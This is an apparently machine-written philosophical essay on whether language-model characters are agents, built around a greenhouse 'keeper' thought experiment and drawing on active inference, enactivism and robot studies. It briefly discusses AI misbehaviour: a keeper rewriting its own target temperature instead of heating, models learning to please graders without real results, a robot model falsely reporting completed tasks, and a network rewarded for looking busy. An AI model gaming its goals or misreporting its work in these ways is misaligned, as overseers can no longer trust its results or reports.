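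Suppose the keeper has two heaters and assigns a preference of 0.9 to a warm reading and 0.1 to a cold one. The old heater works on half of all nights, at random. The new one either always works or never does, with even odds. Tonight, each has a 50% chance of producing a warm reading, so the pragmatic part of G is 1.20 for both. But trying the new heater will reveal which kind it is, an information gain of ln 2, or 0.69. This lowers its G to 0.51, so the keeper tries it. If the new heater had only a 20% chance of being the kind that always works, its G would rise to 1.36 and the keeper would stay with the old one.

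*Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* quotes a summary by Millidge and colleagues of how active inference agents plan. Such an agent assumes that it has reached its goal and infers which actions it most probably took, whereas an ordinary planner works out what it must do to reach the goal.

*The Problem of Meaning* argues that the imperative to minimise expected free energy could be an artificial agent's own norm, and so give it a meaningful environment. It also considers the objection that such a program might model an autonomous agent without being one, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. Another difficulty is that the calculation needs preferred outcomes. An organism's body supplies many of these, whereas the keeper's come from whoever programs it.

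*The two conceptions of Active Inference* distinguishes active inference as an architecture for intelligence from active inference as a theory of agency, and the two require different things of a system. The architecture requires something that computes quantities like expected free energy (G), and nobody designs transformers to do that. The theory of agency may require only that we can describe a system as if it minimised free energy, which would make it much easier for a language model to qualify, and probably for a thermostat as well.

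### Passive models or atypical agents?

In pretraining, a network's loss for each token is −ln p(next token | context), which is the surprise term. If the training text reads "by noon the thermometer read 20" and the network gives "20" a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.0. If a weight update raises the probability to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.92. The network computes a probability for every token, so surprise can be calculated directly, without an upper bound. But the text is already written, so the network's outputs cannot change the thermometer reading, and the loss can fall only through changes to the model.

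In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) argue that brains and generative AI differ fundamentally. Both use generative models, but an organism's model has to control interactions that keep it alive, so it must capture the sensory consequences of action. The organism constantly tests its model by intervening in the world, and they hold that genuine understanding depends on this. In the paper's highlights, reproduced in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024), they add that purposive interaction gives organisms a "sense of mattering" on which later knowledge rests. They also suggest that future AI might learn what it can do in a world before, or instead of, training passively.

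The point about testing is a good one, because if gardeners light the stove mainly on mornings that are already turning warm, a log of their work will make the stove seem more effective than it is. Someone who lights it on random mornings will learn its real effect. However, human writing contains many reports of such trials, so a network can learn a good deal about stoves from them. It is much less likely to learn what effects its own outputs have, because most of its training text is about other things.

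In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) think that a language model's passivity is a matter of degree. Its outputs affect the world when people publish them, carry out the plans in them, feed them to other software or pick up ideas from them. Some of these effects later appear in text that developers use for training. Kulveit and colleagues therefore treat outputs as the active states of the model's Markov blanket and call language models atypical active inference agents. They also distinguish being physically situated from having a tangible body, and claim only that language models are physically situated.

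In 2023, such models mostly lacked a way to perceive the effects of their actions. Developers trained a new generation about once a year, and a deployed model received little feedback from what it did. Kulveit and colleagues expected this feedback loop to tighten through training on published outputs of earlier models, fine-tuning on conversations with users, and continuous updating from live use. A loop is tighter if it runs faster, if successive models share more of their weights, and if the model's own interactions make up more of the training data.

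They predicted that tighter loops would make models more self-aware. They illustrated this with a person whose only sensory input is the feed from dozens of security cameras. Knowing their own hair colour would help the person find themselves on the screens, but waving a hand would work much better.

They also expected models to learn to change the world to fit their predictions. In the forum post's example, a model finds a good way to explain a formula. Students learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next round of training strengthens the computation that produced it. According to the post, the model doesn't have to want anything for this to happen.

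This seems right, but it weakens the case for calling the result agency. The explanation persists because it left copies of itself, much like the footpath across grass. When developers train on the new text, they treat it as fixed and do not measure whether an earlier output made it easier to predict. A disposition to make the world predictable might spread this way, but the procedure does not directly select for it.

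### How far the loop has tightened

Since 2023, developers have closed several feedback loops, though not always the one Kulveit and colleagues described. Barandiaran and Almendros explain the main training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a network's replies, and training makes well-rated replies more likely. Other methods use a second model to score each step of a written chain of reasoning, or compare several chains and favour the better ones. All of these methods make a network learn from the results of its own outputs, but the result is a reward rather than a failed prediction, and it often comes from a grader that only reads the text. A keeper trained this way might learn to write advice that graders like without finding out whether a greenhouse became warmer.

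Training on model outputs has also become routine. In Constitutional AI, a network criticises and revises its own replies according to written principles, and developers then train it to predict the revised versions. DeepSeek's developers trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples of reasoning that a large model had generated. Such training resembles the first route but has a shorter delay. Unless something external checks the text, though, the network has more contact with its own habits than with the world.

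Tool use gives a model contact with the world. A model that runs a search or a program receives the result within seconds, and an unexpected result can change its next step. This answers much of the original complaint, but what the model learns usually stays in the context. In active inference terms, the system has changed its beliefs about one situation without improving its general model. Training on long tasks with tools connects these two kinds of change, because a reward at the end of a task can alter how the network acts on results along the way.

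### Why images do not supply a body

Perception may require more than the answers that tools return. In 2001, the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed the sensorimotor view, on which to perceive is to master how sensing changes with movement. If you turn your head left, the scene slides to the right. A tomato takes up more of your view as you walk towards it, and its far side appears as you walk around it. Someone who has mastered these regularities sees a solid object, even though only one side is visible at a time.

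Barandiaran and Almendros argue that accepting images as well as text, as many language models now do, turns the "library" a model draws on into a "media-library" without giving it a body. Such a model finds correlations between pictures and words, but it analyses a still image and does not explore a scene by looking around. What it does has no effect on what it sees next. The forum post describes such a model a little more favourably, comparing it to a prisoner in a cave who has a periscope.

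This argument is convincing about training on stored images, because even a video shows how a view changes without recording the commands that moved the camera. But a model trained this way might still be able to use a body if someone connected one, and Barandiaran and Almendros expect robotic bodies to have a significant effect. They also require that the exploration serve a goal of the system's own, and a robotic body could make exploration possible without providing such a goal.

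### Language models in control of robots

In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to a small wheeled robot with a camera and told it to find a toy penguin and touch it. At each step the model received a new image, along with all earlier images and its own written reasoning, and chose to advance, reverse or rotate. It succeeded in four of five trials. In the fifth, the robot, which had no sense of touch, got stuck against a table leg.

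In one run, the robot drove 60 centimetres forward and the penguin disappeared from view. The model inferred that the penguin must now be to the left and turned the robot 25 degrees that way. This is a simple case of working out how a movement has changed what the camera shows. In another task, the robot had to knock the penguin over. After the first collision, the camera was too close to show whether the penguin had fallen, so the model backed the robot up to look, saw that the penguin was still standing and struck again. Backing up was useful only for the information it provided. The model fully succeeded at this task in two of five trials.

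Spinelli and Martins take these results as signs of a world model in a system with no experience of a body. The evidence is thin, with only one model and five trials per task, and outsiders cannot easily check what GPT-5.1's training included. In the same run, the model lost sight of the penguin again and mistakenly drove towards a different one in the distance, although it had just inferred that its target was close by on the left. A further test would be to swap the left and right commands without telling the model. If it only applied what people have written about driving, it should keep turning the wrong way, but if it was learning how this robot responds to commands, it should adapt after a few turns.

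Earlier models did badly on a broader test. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), in *Butter-Bench*, had language models direct a delivery robot in a series of household tasks, five times each. The robot had its own mapping and obstacle avoidance, so the models chose only high-level actions. Three people did the same tasks from a computer with the same tools, as the company behind the test, Andon Labs, also describes in *LLM robots can't pass butter*. The results for four of the six models and the human operators were:

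| | Find the package | Notice that the user has moved | Plan a route in stages | Average of all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 100% | 0% | 20% | 27% |
| Human operators | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60% to luck, because repeated failed attempts made the robot drift around a corner and end up near its destination. In early trials, models sent the robot down stairs until the researchers told them that it had wheels. Gemini ER 1.5 scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Google had fine-tuned it for reasoning about physical settings. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

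The human operators had never been inside this robot's body either, but they had spent their lives moving around in bodies of their own, which gives some support to the sensorimotor view. They were also better at noticing that a person was missing from a room, and the test cannot separate the effects of these two advantages.

A system might also work out what kind of body it has. In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) sent sensor data from a moving robot to Gemini 2.0 Flash and repeatedly asked what sort of thing was moving. The model first answered that it was a static sensing unit but soon settled on a mobile indoor robot. Without the camera, it often identified itself as a hovering drone. Without a memory of earlier answers, its scores fluctuated between 0 and 5 out of 5.

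These results do not meet the sensorimotor requirement because a separate mapping algorithm chose every movement. The model could infer what it was from how it moved, but it could not test which changes in its input its own actions caused. The statistical analysis also suggested that the model used its guess about what it was to interpret its movements more than it used its movements to form that guess. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute this to what the model already knew from training, and contrast it with infants, who start without such knowledge.

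Memory does not guarantee contact with the world either. In *From Language to Action* (2026), a language model with working memory and a memory of past episodes ran a robot in a simulated household. It adapted its plans to experience, but it also hallucinated that it had completed tasks. An agent that does this treats its prediction as an observation. The copies of Claude on the simulated island also had a persistent record, but the hourly reset erased what they had built in the world.

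### Does the character or the network have the contact?

The skill in these studies probably belongs to the network rather than to the character. If an experimenter changed the robot's character from a helpful pilot to a pirate halfway through a run and kept the images the same, the pirate would presumably also know that the penguin was on the left. A real case suggests the same. eWeek's *When Robots Panic* (2025) reports that a robot in the Andon Labs experiment responded to a request for butter with panic about death and a musical. Its voice changed a great deal, although its wheels and camera stayed the same.

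The history of a run is harder to assign. Shanahan describes a conversation as one path through a vast tree of possible continuations, because a user can rewind it and sample a different one. A robot limits this freedom, since an operator can restore the context from before the penguin fell, but the penguin will still be on the floor. A character that acts in a room therefore has a past that nobody can fully undo. However, that past belongs first to the thread, so the sulky pirate would have the same past if it took over the thread.

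The preferences most plausibly belong to the character, since keepers with different target temperatures can share every belief about the heater and still rank the same actions differently. Millidge and colleagues describe an inverted question, in which one assumes the goal was achieved and infers the actions, and this fits a language model surprisingly well. A network that continues a competent keeper's log has to estimate what someone who kept the greenhouse at 20 degrees would have done next. But the network is estimating text, and it would continue an incompetent keeper's log just as readily.

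### The keeper's contact with the greenhouse

In version A, the keeper's predictions about the temperature are never tested against a real temperature. The network can produce an unlikely reading because the sampling program sometimes draws an unlikely token, but that token still comes from the network's own distribution, so nothing in the story could reveal that the network's predictions about stoves are wrong.

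The user in version B can. The keeper can also reduce its uncertainty by asking whether there is frost on the glass. But it cannot look for itself, so any regularities it learns link its questions to the user's answers.

In Version C, the keeper can act on the air as well as revise its beliefs about it. Its body is still very limited, with one number as input, one as output, and a sensor that never moves. An experimenter could still test for a little mastery by rewiring the heater so that higher settings give less heat. A keeper that worked this out from the readings would have learned something about its own effects that it could not have learned from a gardening book.

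In version D, the keeper can write that discovery in its notes. Another keeper voiced by the same network would not have the discovery, so some of the contact with the world belongs to this character, or at least to its file. But the notes also contain the target, which gives the keeper a third way to lower its free energy. Instead of heating the greenhouse, it can change "20" to "16". A tomato plant cannot do this, because the temperature it needs is not written in a file. If the model's expectation in this section's first example were reversed in the same way, giving cold air a probability of 0.9, the surprise at a low reading would drop from 1.71 to 0.20, the same level the heater would have brought it to.

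## Can one agent run inside another's computation?

The keeper in version D can rewrite its own target, but a network computes every word of the edit, and that network may have goals of its own. If the keeper is an agent, it is a case of nested agency, in which one agent exists within the parts or the computation of another system. Three arrangements fit this description:

- An agent can consist of other agents, as an animal consists of cells or a company of people.
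- A program can simulate an agent, such as a robot that exists only in software.
- A network can voice a character.

In each case, a single physical event can be both an action by the inner system and something that happens in the outer one, though the arrangements differ in most other ways.

| | Cell in an animal | Simulated robot | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it help make up the outer system? | Yes | No | No |
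| Does it have parts of its own? | Yes, molecules | Yes, states in the program | Unclear |
| What determines the results of its actions? | Physics, including the rest of the body | Rules fixed by a programmer | In a story, the network; with tools, the real world |
| Could the outer system have goals? | Yes | Usually not | Possibly |

Animals therefore show that nesting is possible, but a cell brings its own working machinery to the arrangement, and a character may not.

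### Agents made of agents

Enactivists discuss this arrangement as collective agency. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, reserve the term for an agent whose parts are also agents, and test several candidates against the three conditions of the 2009 definition. Computer models can reproduce a flock of birds with three rules: avoid collisions, match your neighbours' velocity and stay near the centre. Stapleton and Froese allow that a flock might be an individual and that it largely moves itself. But either the birds follow the rules and there is a flock, or they don't and there is none. The flock cannot do slightly better or worse at remaining a flock, so it has nothing to regulate and fails the normativity condition. (Real flocks may be less all-or-nothing than this, since they can lose stragglers.)

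An ant colony is a better candidate. Its members cannot survive alone, chemical markers determine which ants belong, and the ants' behaviour keeps the colony's food supply and temperature within the ranges it needs. But the colony can move to a new site only if every ant walks there.

An animal's cells raise the opposite problem, because the body may control them too tightly. It restricts when they divide and can make them destroy themselves. Stapleton and Froese ask whether the body "confiscates" the cell's agency. They suggest that a cell, at its own scale, normally interacts with its immediate surroundings rather than with the body as a whole. Those surroundings are inside a body and leave the cell fewer options. This seems right for a white blood cell that chases a bacterium, since the cell does the chasing with its own machinery.

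In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) argues that some groups, and some combinations of a person and a device, also meet the 2009 conditions, partly because an observer can draw the boundary in more than one place. The kitten warmed by its mother is not an agent in that exchange, but if we treat the cat family as one system, the source of the movement is inside it. Tomczyk concedes that in all these cases it is a living part that meets the conditions. By this reasoning, the keeper and the user in version B might together be an agent, because the user has needs and can act on them. The keeper would gain no agency of its own, just as a calculator gains none from the accountant who uses it.

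### A pattern that keeps itself going

Simulated agents don't need living parts, so they are a closer comparison for characters. The simplest well-studied candidate is the glider in Conway's Game of Life. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are, and every other cell is off. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that reappears after four steps, shifted one cell diagonally.

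Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, began to analyse gliders as self-producing systems in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), he counts the empty cells next to the live ones as part of the glider, because the live cells change correctly only if those neighbours are empty. These empty cells also form the glider's boundary.

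Beer then measured what a glider can survive. The ring around it has 24 cells, each on or off, which gives 2²⁴ or 16,777,216 possible surroundings. Beer tried all of them on the glider's two basic shapes, the wedge and the rocket. Within one step, 99.57% of the surroundings destroyed the wedge and 99.87% destroyed the rocket. The survivable ones fall into six classes according to how they change the glider's shape or orientation. When Beer let the surroundings develop by the ordinary rule, only 4,458 of the 72,440 that a wedge survives for one step let it survive a second, and only 2,241 let it last more than ten.

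In most models of simple organisms, the modeller decides what counts as death, for example by declaring a cell dead when some chemical falls below a set level. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, instead derived the glider's limits from its own organisation. They mapped which local changes in a glider make which others possible, a network of 352 processes and 5,912 links, and used this map to work out which surroundings a glider survives. The result matched Beer's exhaustive test. They acknowledge that an observer still has to decide whether a glider that breaks up and immediately re-forms has survived.

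The glider therefore has a good claim to individuality, but its claim to agency is much weaker. The enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo objects that self-production alone supplies only one standard, whether the system survives or disintegrates, and that an agent must also regulate itself with respect to the limits of what it can survive. Beer replies that no separate adaptive process is needed, because each disturbance the glider survives leaves it in a particular state, which affects what it can survive next. The glider's past does affect its future in this way, but that does not show that the glider steers away from danger, and the survival figures suggest that it does very little of that.

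These results hold within the grid. The computer's memory contains physical states in the arrangement that the glider requires, but the memory is not at risk when the glider breaks up. Some memory cells then hold 0 instead of 1, and they still work normally.

### Habits in a simulated robot

*Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual* (Egbert, 2018) applies the 2009 definition to a candidate that can do more than a glider. Like the earlier work on habits, it uses a simulated robot whose repeated movements settle into self-maintaining patterns. The candidate for agency is one of these patterns, not the robot or the program, and a single robot could have several.

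Egbert argues that specific structures in the simulation are autonomous individuals that can adapt to changes in their environment in ways that help them persist. This goes beyond the glider results because it concerns regulation as well as survival. Egbert compares this adaptation to the two kinds of bacterial chemotaxis. Suppose a robot has a habit of circling a lamp, and the lamp becomes dimmer. If the robot moves closer because its controller always seeks a certain brightness, it resembles a bacterium that follows a chemical whether or not it can use that chemical. If the robot moves closer because the habit is weakening, it resembles the bacterium that Egbert and colleagues simulated, which responds to how well its metabolism is working. There is a stronger case in the second example that the habit has a norm of its own.

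If Egbert is right, these structures meet the individuality condition in the simulated world and have some claim to meeting the other two. They might also do so in the real world, because an engineer could connect the same controller to a physical robot. The habit would then consist of real movements that an obstacle could interrupt. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a self-sustaining network of ways of sensing and moving can be the basis of agency. A sceptic could still point out that the controller's records gain and lose strength by a rule that a programmer wrote.

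### Does the host do all the causal work?

The program that runs the Game of Life contains no instruction about gliders. The state of the grid and the update rule fully determine the next state, so there seems to be nothing left for a glider to cause. Philosophers call this the causal exclusion argument. Jaegwon Kim developed the best-known version, against the view that mental states cause behaviour alongside the brain's physical states. Applied to characters, the argument implies that the keeper produces none of the words, because the network's computation produces them all.

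One reply appeals to levels of description. Beer distinguishes the rule for individual cells from a second rule that applies only to gliders and gives a glider's next state from its present state and the class of disturbance. Suppose a glider in the wedge state turns into its mirror image, rotated by a quarter turn. Listing the 24 cells around it would explain this in too much detail, because 21,112 different surroundings have this kind of effect on a wedge. The list would also leave out the glider's present state, which matters because every one of those surroundings destroys a glider in the rocket state. The higher-level description includes both things that made the difference, the glider's state and the class of disturbance.

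The social theorist Dave Elder-Vass gives a similar defense of the causal powers of groups, which Tomczyk endorses. A queue can make a newcomer wait, although no single person in it has that power. The queue still has this power even if we can explain how the relationships between its members produce it. If such explanations eliminated causal powers, hardly anything would have them, since we can explain most things by the interactions of their parts. The exclusion argument would also imply that bacteria are not agents, because their molecules would be the only causes of what they do.

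This is a good reply, but the glider and the bacterium still differ. The molecules that carry out the bacterium's activity are parts of the bacterium, whereas the processor is not part of the glider. Somebody could run the Game of Life by hand with stones on a Go board. The arrangement of the stones would determine what the person did next, so the glider would still make a difference, but no stone would act on another.

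A character can make a difference in the same way. In version C, an experimenter could word the keeper's description in 50 different ways, with some specifying a target of 20 degrees and others 15. If the 20-degree descriptions all lead to similar heater settings, and the 15-degree descriptions all lead to lower ones, the keeper's target explains the settings better than any particular string of tokens does. The target would then be a cause of the settings, although the dial on a thermostat is also a cause in this sense.

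The objection still has some force for characters because of what the network has learned. The rule of the Game of Life refers only to a cell and its neighbours, so a glider holds together because of how its cells are arranged. But much of what makes the keeper consistent was already in the weights before anyone described the keeper.

### Simulated needs

Even if an inner system has causes and effects of its own, it may have nothing at stake. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which works towards a general theory of agency, objects to ascribing agency wherever an observer can identify a preferred state, and argues that an account of agency should not separate a system's organisation from material self-production. A simulated metabolism produces no material. When the bacterium in Egbert and colleagues' chemotaxis model runs out of food, some numbers in the program fall, but the computer running it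 is unaffected.

The usual reply is multiple realisation, the idea that different materials can have the same organisation. Maturana and Varela, whose work on self-production underlies the 2009 definition, distinguished a system's organisation, the set of relations that make it the kind of thing it is, from its structure, the actual components. Beer illustrates this with a pressure vessel, whose walls must contain a gas whatever their molecules are doing. Varela later extended self-production to systems outside chemistry, and Stapleton and Froese consider it an open question whether an artificial system could have the required organisation.

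Multiple realisation helps only if the new components really stand in the required relations. A drawing of a pressure vessel contains no gas, whatever it is drawn on, and the simulated bacterium seems to be like the drawing in this respect. Its numbers do affect one another, as a defender could point out, but they cannot fall apart. A variable called "food" still exists when its value is zero, whereas the cells that remain when a glider dies no longer make up a glider. For Beer and colleagues, a system has limits of its own only if it emerges from an underlying medium into which it can decay. *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) uses the glider to illustrate three kinds of fragility involved in precariousness: systemic, processual and thermodynamic.

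So the glider really is precarious in the grid, though nothing in the room depends on it. Being able to pause the program for a year and then resume it does not rule out precariousness, since laboratories also freeze bacteria and revive them years later. What a system needs while it is running is more informative, and a glider needs suitable surroundings at every step.

A character needs much less. In version A, the network can write that the keeper freezes to death and, in the next paragraph, that it was a dream. The text describes the keeper's need for warmth, as the drawing depicts the gas, and the text can continue whether or not that need is met. Even in version C, where the greenhouse is real, the description of the keeper lasts without upkeep.

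### Does a character have parts of its own?

The cells that make up a glider at a given moment are fairly easy to identify, but what makes up a keeper is much harder to identify because different characters may share some of the network's machinery, as Gilg and colleagues' results suggest.

Theorists of collective agency have faced a version of this problem. John Mingers objects that a group cannot produce itself, because it does not produce the people in it. People can also leave a group or belong to several at once, so its boundary is unclear. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this difficulty by treating acts of communication, rather than people, as the parts of a social system. Each act consists of information, an utterance and somebody's understanding of it, and each gives rise to further acts.

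This suggests that a character's parts could be its lines. Each line the keeper speaks makes later lines in the same manner more likely, so the lines might form a system that produces more lines like them. Mingers objects that Luhmann does not explain how communications arise from the people who make them, and one could similarly object that the neural network writes the keeper's lines. This objection is not decisive, because a live cell in the Game of Life also needs a computer to apply the rule. Luhmann also requires that communications be understood, which is a bigger problem for version A, where only the neural network could understand the keeper.

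An experimenter could test the proposal with a rough equivalent of Beer and colleagues' map. They would delete the keeper's earlier lines one at a time, have the network continue from each altered text, and record how much the keeper's manner and choices change. They would do the same with the description and everyone else's lines. The keeper has something like a self-sustaining organisation if its later lines depend mainly on its own earlier ones, but is closer to an echo of the description if they depend mainly on that, since somebody else wrote it. Version D has the best chance of passing because the keeper's edits can gradually replace the original description.

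### When the network also writes the world

In version A, one network generates both the keeper's choices and their results. This alone does not distinguish the keeper from other candidates for agency, because one rule updates both a glider and everything around it in the Game of Life, and the same laws of physics govern a bacterium and its food.

The important difference is how much the rule can take into account. In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours, so events elsewhere on the grid can affect a glider only by spreading step by step. When a network writes the noon temperature, it can use the whole story, so the title, the tone and how hard the keeper has worked may all affect whether the stove works.

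To check this, an experimenter could keep the stove, the weather and the keeper's actions the same and change only the title, from "The Winter Rescue" to "The Last Frost". If the temperature at noon changes, the keeper's success depends on the kind of story it is in. The keeper would then not be coping with conditions independent of its story, whereas even a simulated robot does so when a programmer has fixed the rules of its world. A capable network might keep the temperatures consistent under many such changes, which would make the keeper more like the robot.

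The problem does not arise in versions C and D, where the air is real. In both, the keeper runs inside the network's computation but acts in the same physical world as the network's hardware, much as a cell shares a world with the animal around it.

### When the network and the character have different goals

In an animal, conflicting goals help to distinguish the inner system from the outer one. For example, a cancer cell multiplies at the body's expense, and the body can make a damaged cell destroy itself. With a language model character, both sides of such a conflict would have to appear in the same stream of text.

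Suppose training has rewarded a network for looking busy, and the keeper's description says to leave the heater alone unless the temperature is at least two degrees off target. In version C, the keeper still changes the setting every hour. The network's training might be causing this, or the keeper might just be bad at following its own rule.

The experimenter could put other characters in the same setup, such as a lazy one and one who dislikes waste. If they all adjust the heater every hour, contrary to their descriptions, the tendency probably belongs to the network or to whatever post-training added to it. If only restless characters do so, the tendency probably belongs to the character. The experimenter could then lock the heater. A network with a goal of keeping busy should find something else to do, such as writing needless reports, but one with only a habit of changing the setting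 should not. A similar comparison, using characters whose preferences are the opposite of the Assistant's, would make Marks and colleagues' coin-toss result easier to interpret.

Different goals would still not establish that there are two agents, because two agents in conflict must each have some means of pursuing its goal against the other. A novelist who wants to finish a book can write about a sailor who wants to go home, but the sailor can get home only if the novelist writes it. A cancer cell has its own machinery for dividing, whereas any resistance from the keeper would be part of the network's own computation.

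Version D brings the keeper closer to having its own means of restraining the network. After several nights of needless changes, it could write in its notes, "Before touching the heater, check that the error is at least two degrees." The network would compute that sentence too, in the voice of a keeper who cares about the rule, but every hour the sentence would then restrain the network's tendency to make needless changes. If careful keepers regularly wrote such notes, careless ones did not, and the notes worked, the keeper would be regulating its host in a limited way, much as someone who snacks too much stops keeping biscuits in the house.

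## Agency as a matter of degree

The keeper in version D, who can edit its own notes, seems more like an agent than the keeper in version B, who can only ask a user for heat. Comparisons like this lead many researchers to say that agency comes in degrees, which could mean any of four things:

- Agency has a single scale, like height, and some systems have more of it than others.
- Agency has several dimensions, like athletic ability, and a system can be strong in one and weak in another.
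- The boundary between agents and other things is vague, so some cases have no right answer even for someone who knows all the facts.
- We are uncertain whether a particular system is an agent.

Any of these can be true without the others. Height has a single scale, but a fairground can still set an exact minimum height for a ride. A driving test with a written part and a road part has two dimensions, but a candidate either passes or fails each one. A sealed envelope either contains a cheque or doesn't, even if the person holding it puts the chance at 30%. Similarly, a 30% chance that the keeper is an agent would not make it partly an agent.

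The evidence for each claim is also different. A keeper whose heater has eight settings instead of two can control the air more finely, which is a difference on one scale. If the keeper plans better than a bacterium but does less to keep itself going, agency may have several dimensions. It is vague how often the keeper must edit its target for the edits to count as systematic. Once in a thousand hours is too seldom and once a day is probably enough, but there may be no exact number in between. By contrast, an experiment could settle any uncertainty about whether a network takes the keeper's target from its description or from its record of past settings.

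### A range from thermostats to humans

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) defined autonomous agents as systems that pursue their own agenda and whose actions affect what they later sense. Systems that meet this definition range from thermostats, whose environment has temperature as its only variable, to humans, whose environment includes a large part of the world.

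Franklin and Graesser mainly wanted to distinguish agents from ordinary programs, so they needed a threshold. A program that converts a file and then stops falls below it, because its output does not affect what it senses next. A thermostat and a human are both above the threshold, but the definition provides no way to measure how far apart they are. Counting the variables in a system's environment would not be enough, since a weather station can record dozens of them without acting on any.

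### Dung's five dimensions

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes each system by its position on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures | Examples that reach the minimal level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states and restoring them after a disturbance | All living things, chess engines |
| Autonomy | Starting its own behaviour and learning from the world | All animals, game-playing programs that learn |
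| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | All animals, goal-directed robots |
| Planning | Pursuing outcomes for what they lead to later | Scrub jays, reinforcement learning systems |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons that it can reflect on | Humans, perhaps intelligent animals |

A system can have more or less of each dimension of agency. A system with little goal-directedness may act from habit, having learned which actions tend to work. A more goal-directed system represents the outcomes of its actions and chooses between them by their value. Psychologists test animals for goal-directedness by making an outcome less valuable and watching whether the animal stops working for it. An experimenter could test the keeper in a similar way by saying that the tomatoes have been harvested. A keeper who acts for the sake of the plants should then turn the heater off, while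 one who acts from habit may keep heating the empty greenhouse.

Dung's account also has a threshold, because the other four dimensions count only if a system has at least minimal goal-directedness. A robot that moved at random could act without help and change its surroundings, but Dung would not call it an agent. A system is minimally goal-directed if ascribing a goal to it helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. The keeper in version C qualifies, because we can predict its heater settings on nights nobody has observed yet by assuming that it wants 20 degrees. A pocket calculator does not qualify, since it does not keep seeking any state.

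The threshold for agency is probably vague, because ascribing agency can be more or less helpful. Dung accepts that some cases will be borderline but thinks an account of agency would lose much of its value if most were.

The test can also give two results for the same computation. Dung writes that the best way to predict sufficiently complex language models is to ascribe to them the goal of predicting text accurately. That goal would belong to the network, while the goal of a temperature of 20 degrees belongs to the character. The character's goal is more useful for predicting the heater.

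Dung argues that an account of agency should not rule out artificial agents in advance, because such an account could not describe how artificial systems differ in their agency. This is a good reason to measure the five dimensions but a weaker reason to call the systems agents, since an enactivist could use the same measurements to describe how the systems differ without calling them agents.

### Profiles of AI systems

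Under Dung's rule for comparing profiles, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each system scores higher than the other on some dimension, neither has more agency overall.

We can apply this rule to the profiles in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They rate systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (perceiving and affecting an environment), goal complexity and generality (the range of tasks a system can do). Their four examples are AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, two language models and Waymo's self-driving car:

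| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude dominates both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and Waymo dominates AlphaGo. The rule cannot rank the other three pairs. Waymo, for instance, is ahead of Claude on autonomy and efficacy but behind on generality.

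The efficacy score depends on how much a system can change its environment and what kind of environment it is. A system with limited powers scores 1 in a simulated environment, 2 if people have to carry out its suggestions, and 3 if it acts on the physical world directly. The keeper would therefore score at most 1 in version A, 2 in version B and 3 in versions C and D, although the network is the same throughout. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out more generally that one underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings.

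Two scales of efficacy can rank the same systems differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5 above AlphaGo because a chatbot can influence people's decisions, while AlphaGo can affect only a game. Dung's scale would reverse the order. On that scale, a game-playing program has some efficacy, though low, because it acts on its virtual world by itself. A language model without tools has none, because a person has to act on its words. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed their scale for governance, where the possible harm matters most. Dung's scale measures independence from human help, which is closer to the question of minimal agency.

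Some dimensions measure a system's authority rather than how it works. *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted* (2025) quotes an advocacy group's definition of "agentiality" as the degree to which a system is authorised to represent its user. The user in version B could increase the keeper's agentiality by signing a letter that lets it order fuel, without changing how the keeper works.

### A worked comparison

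Suppose we score a bacterium and two versions of the keeper from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. The scores are invented, but the reasons for them are real. The bacterium rebuilds itself and moves under its own power, but it learns little and doesn't plan. The keeper in version B can plan and can learn during a conversation, but it needs the user to work the heater. The keeper in version D sets the heater itself, saves what it learns and has some influence over its own description.

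| | Self-maintenance | Direct effect | Learning | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Version B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Version D | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Version D dominates version B because it is equal on planning and higher on every other dimension. The bacterium scores higher than both keepers on the first two dimensions and lower on the last two, so we cannot rank it against either.

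To get a single ranking, we have to decide how much each dimension matters. A biologist might give self-maintenance 40% of the weight and each of the others 20%. The bacterium's total is then 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.0. An engineer might prefer weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, in the order of the table.

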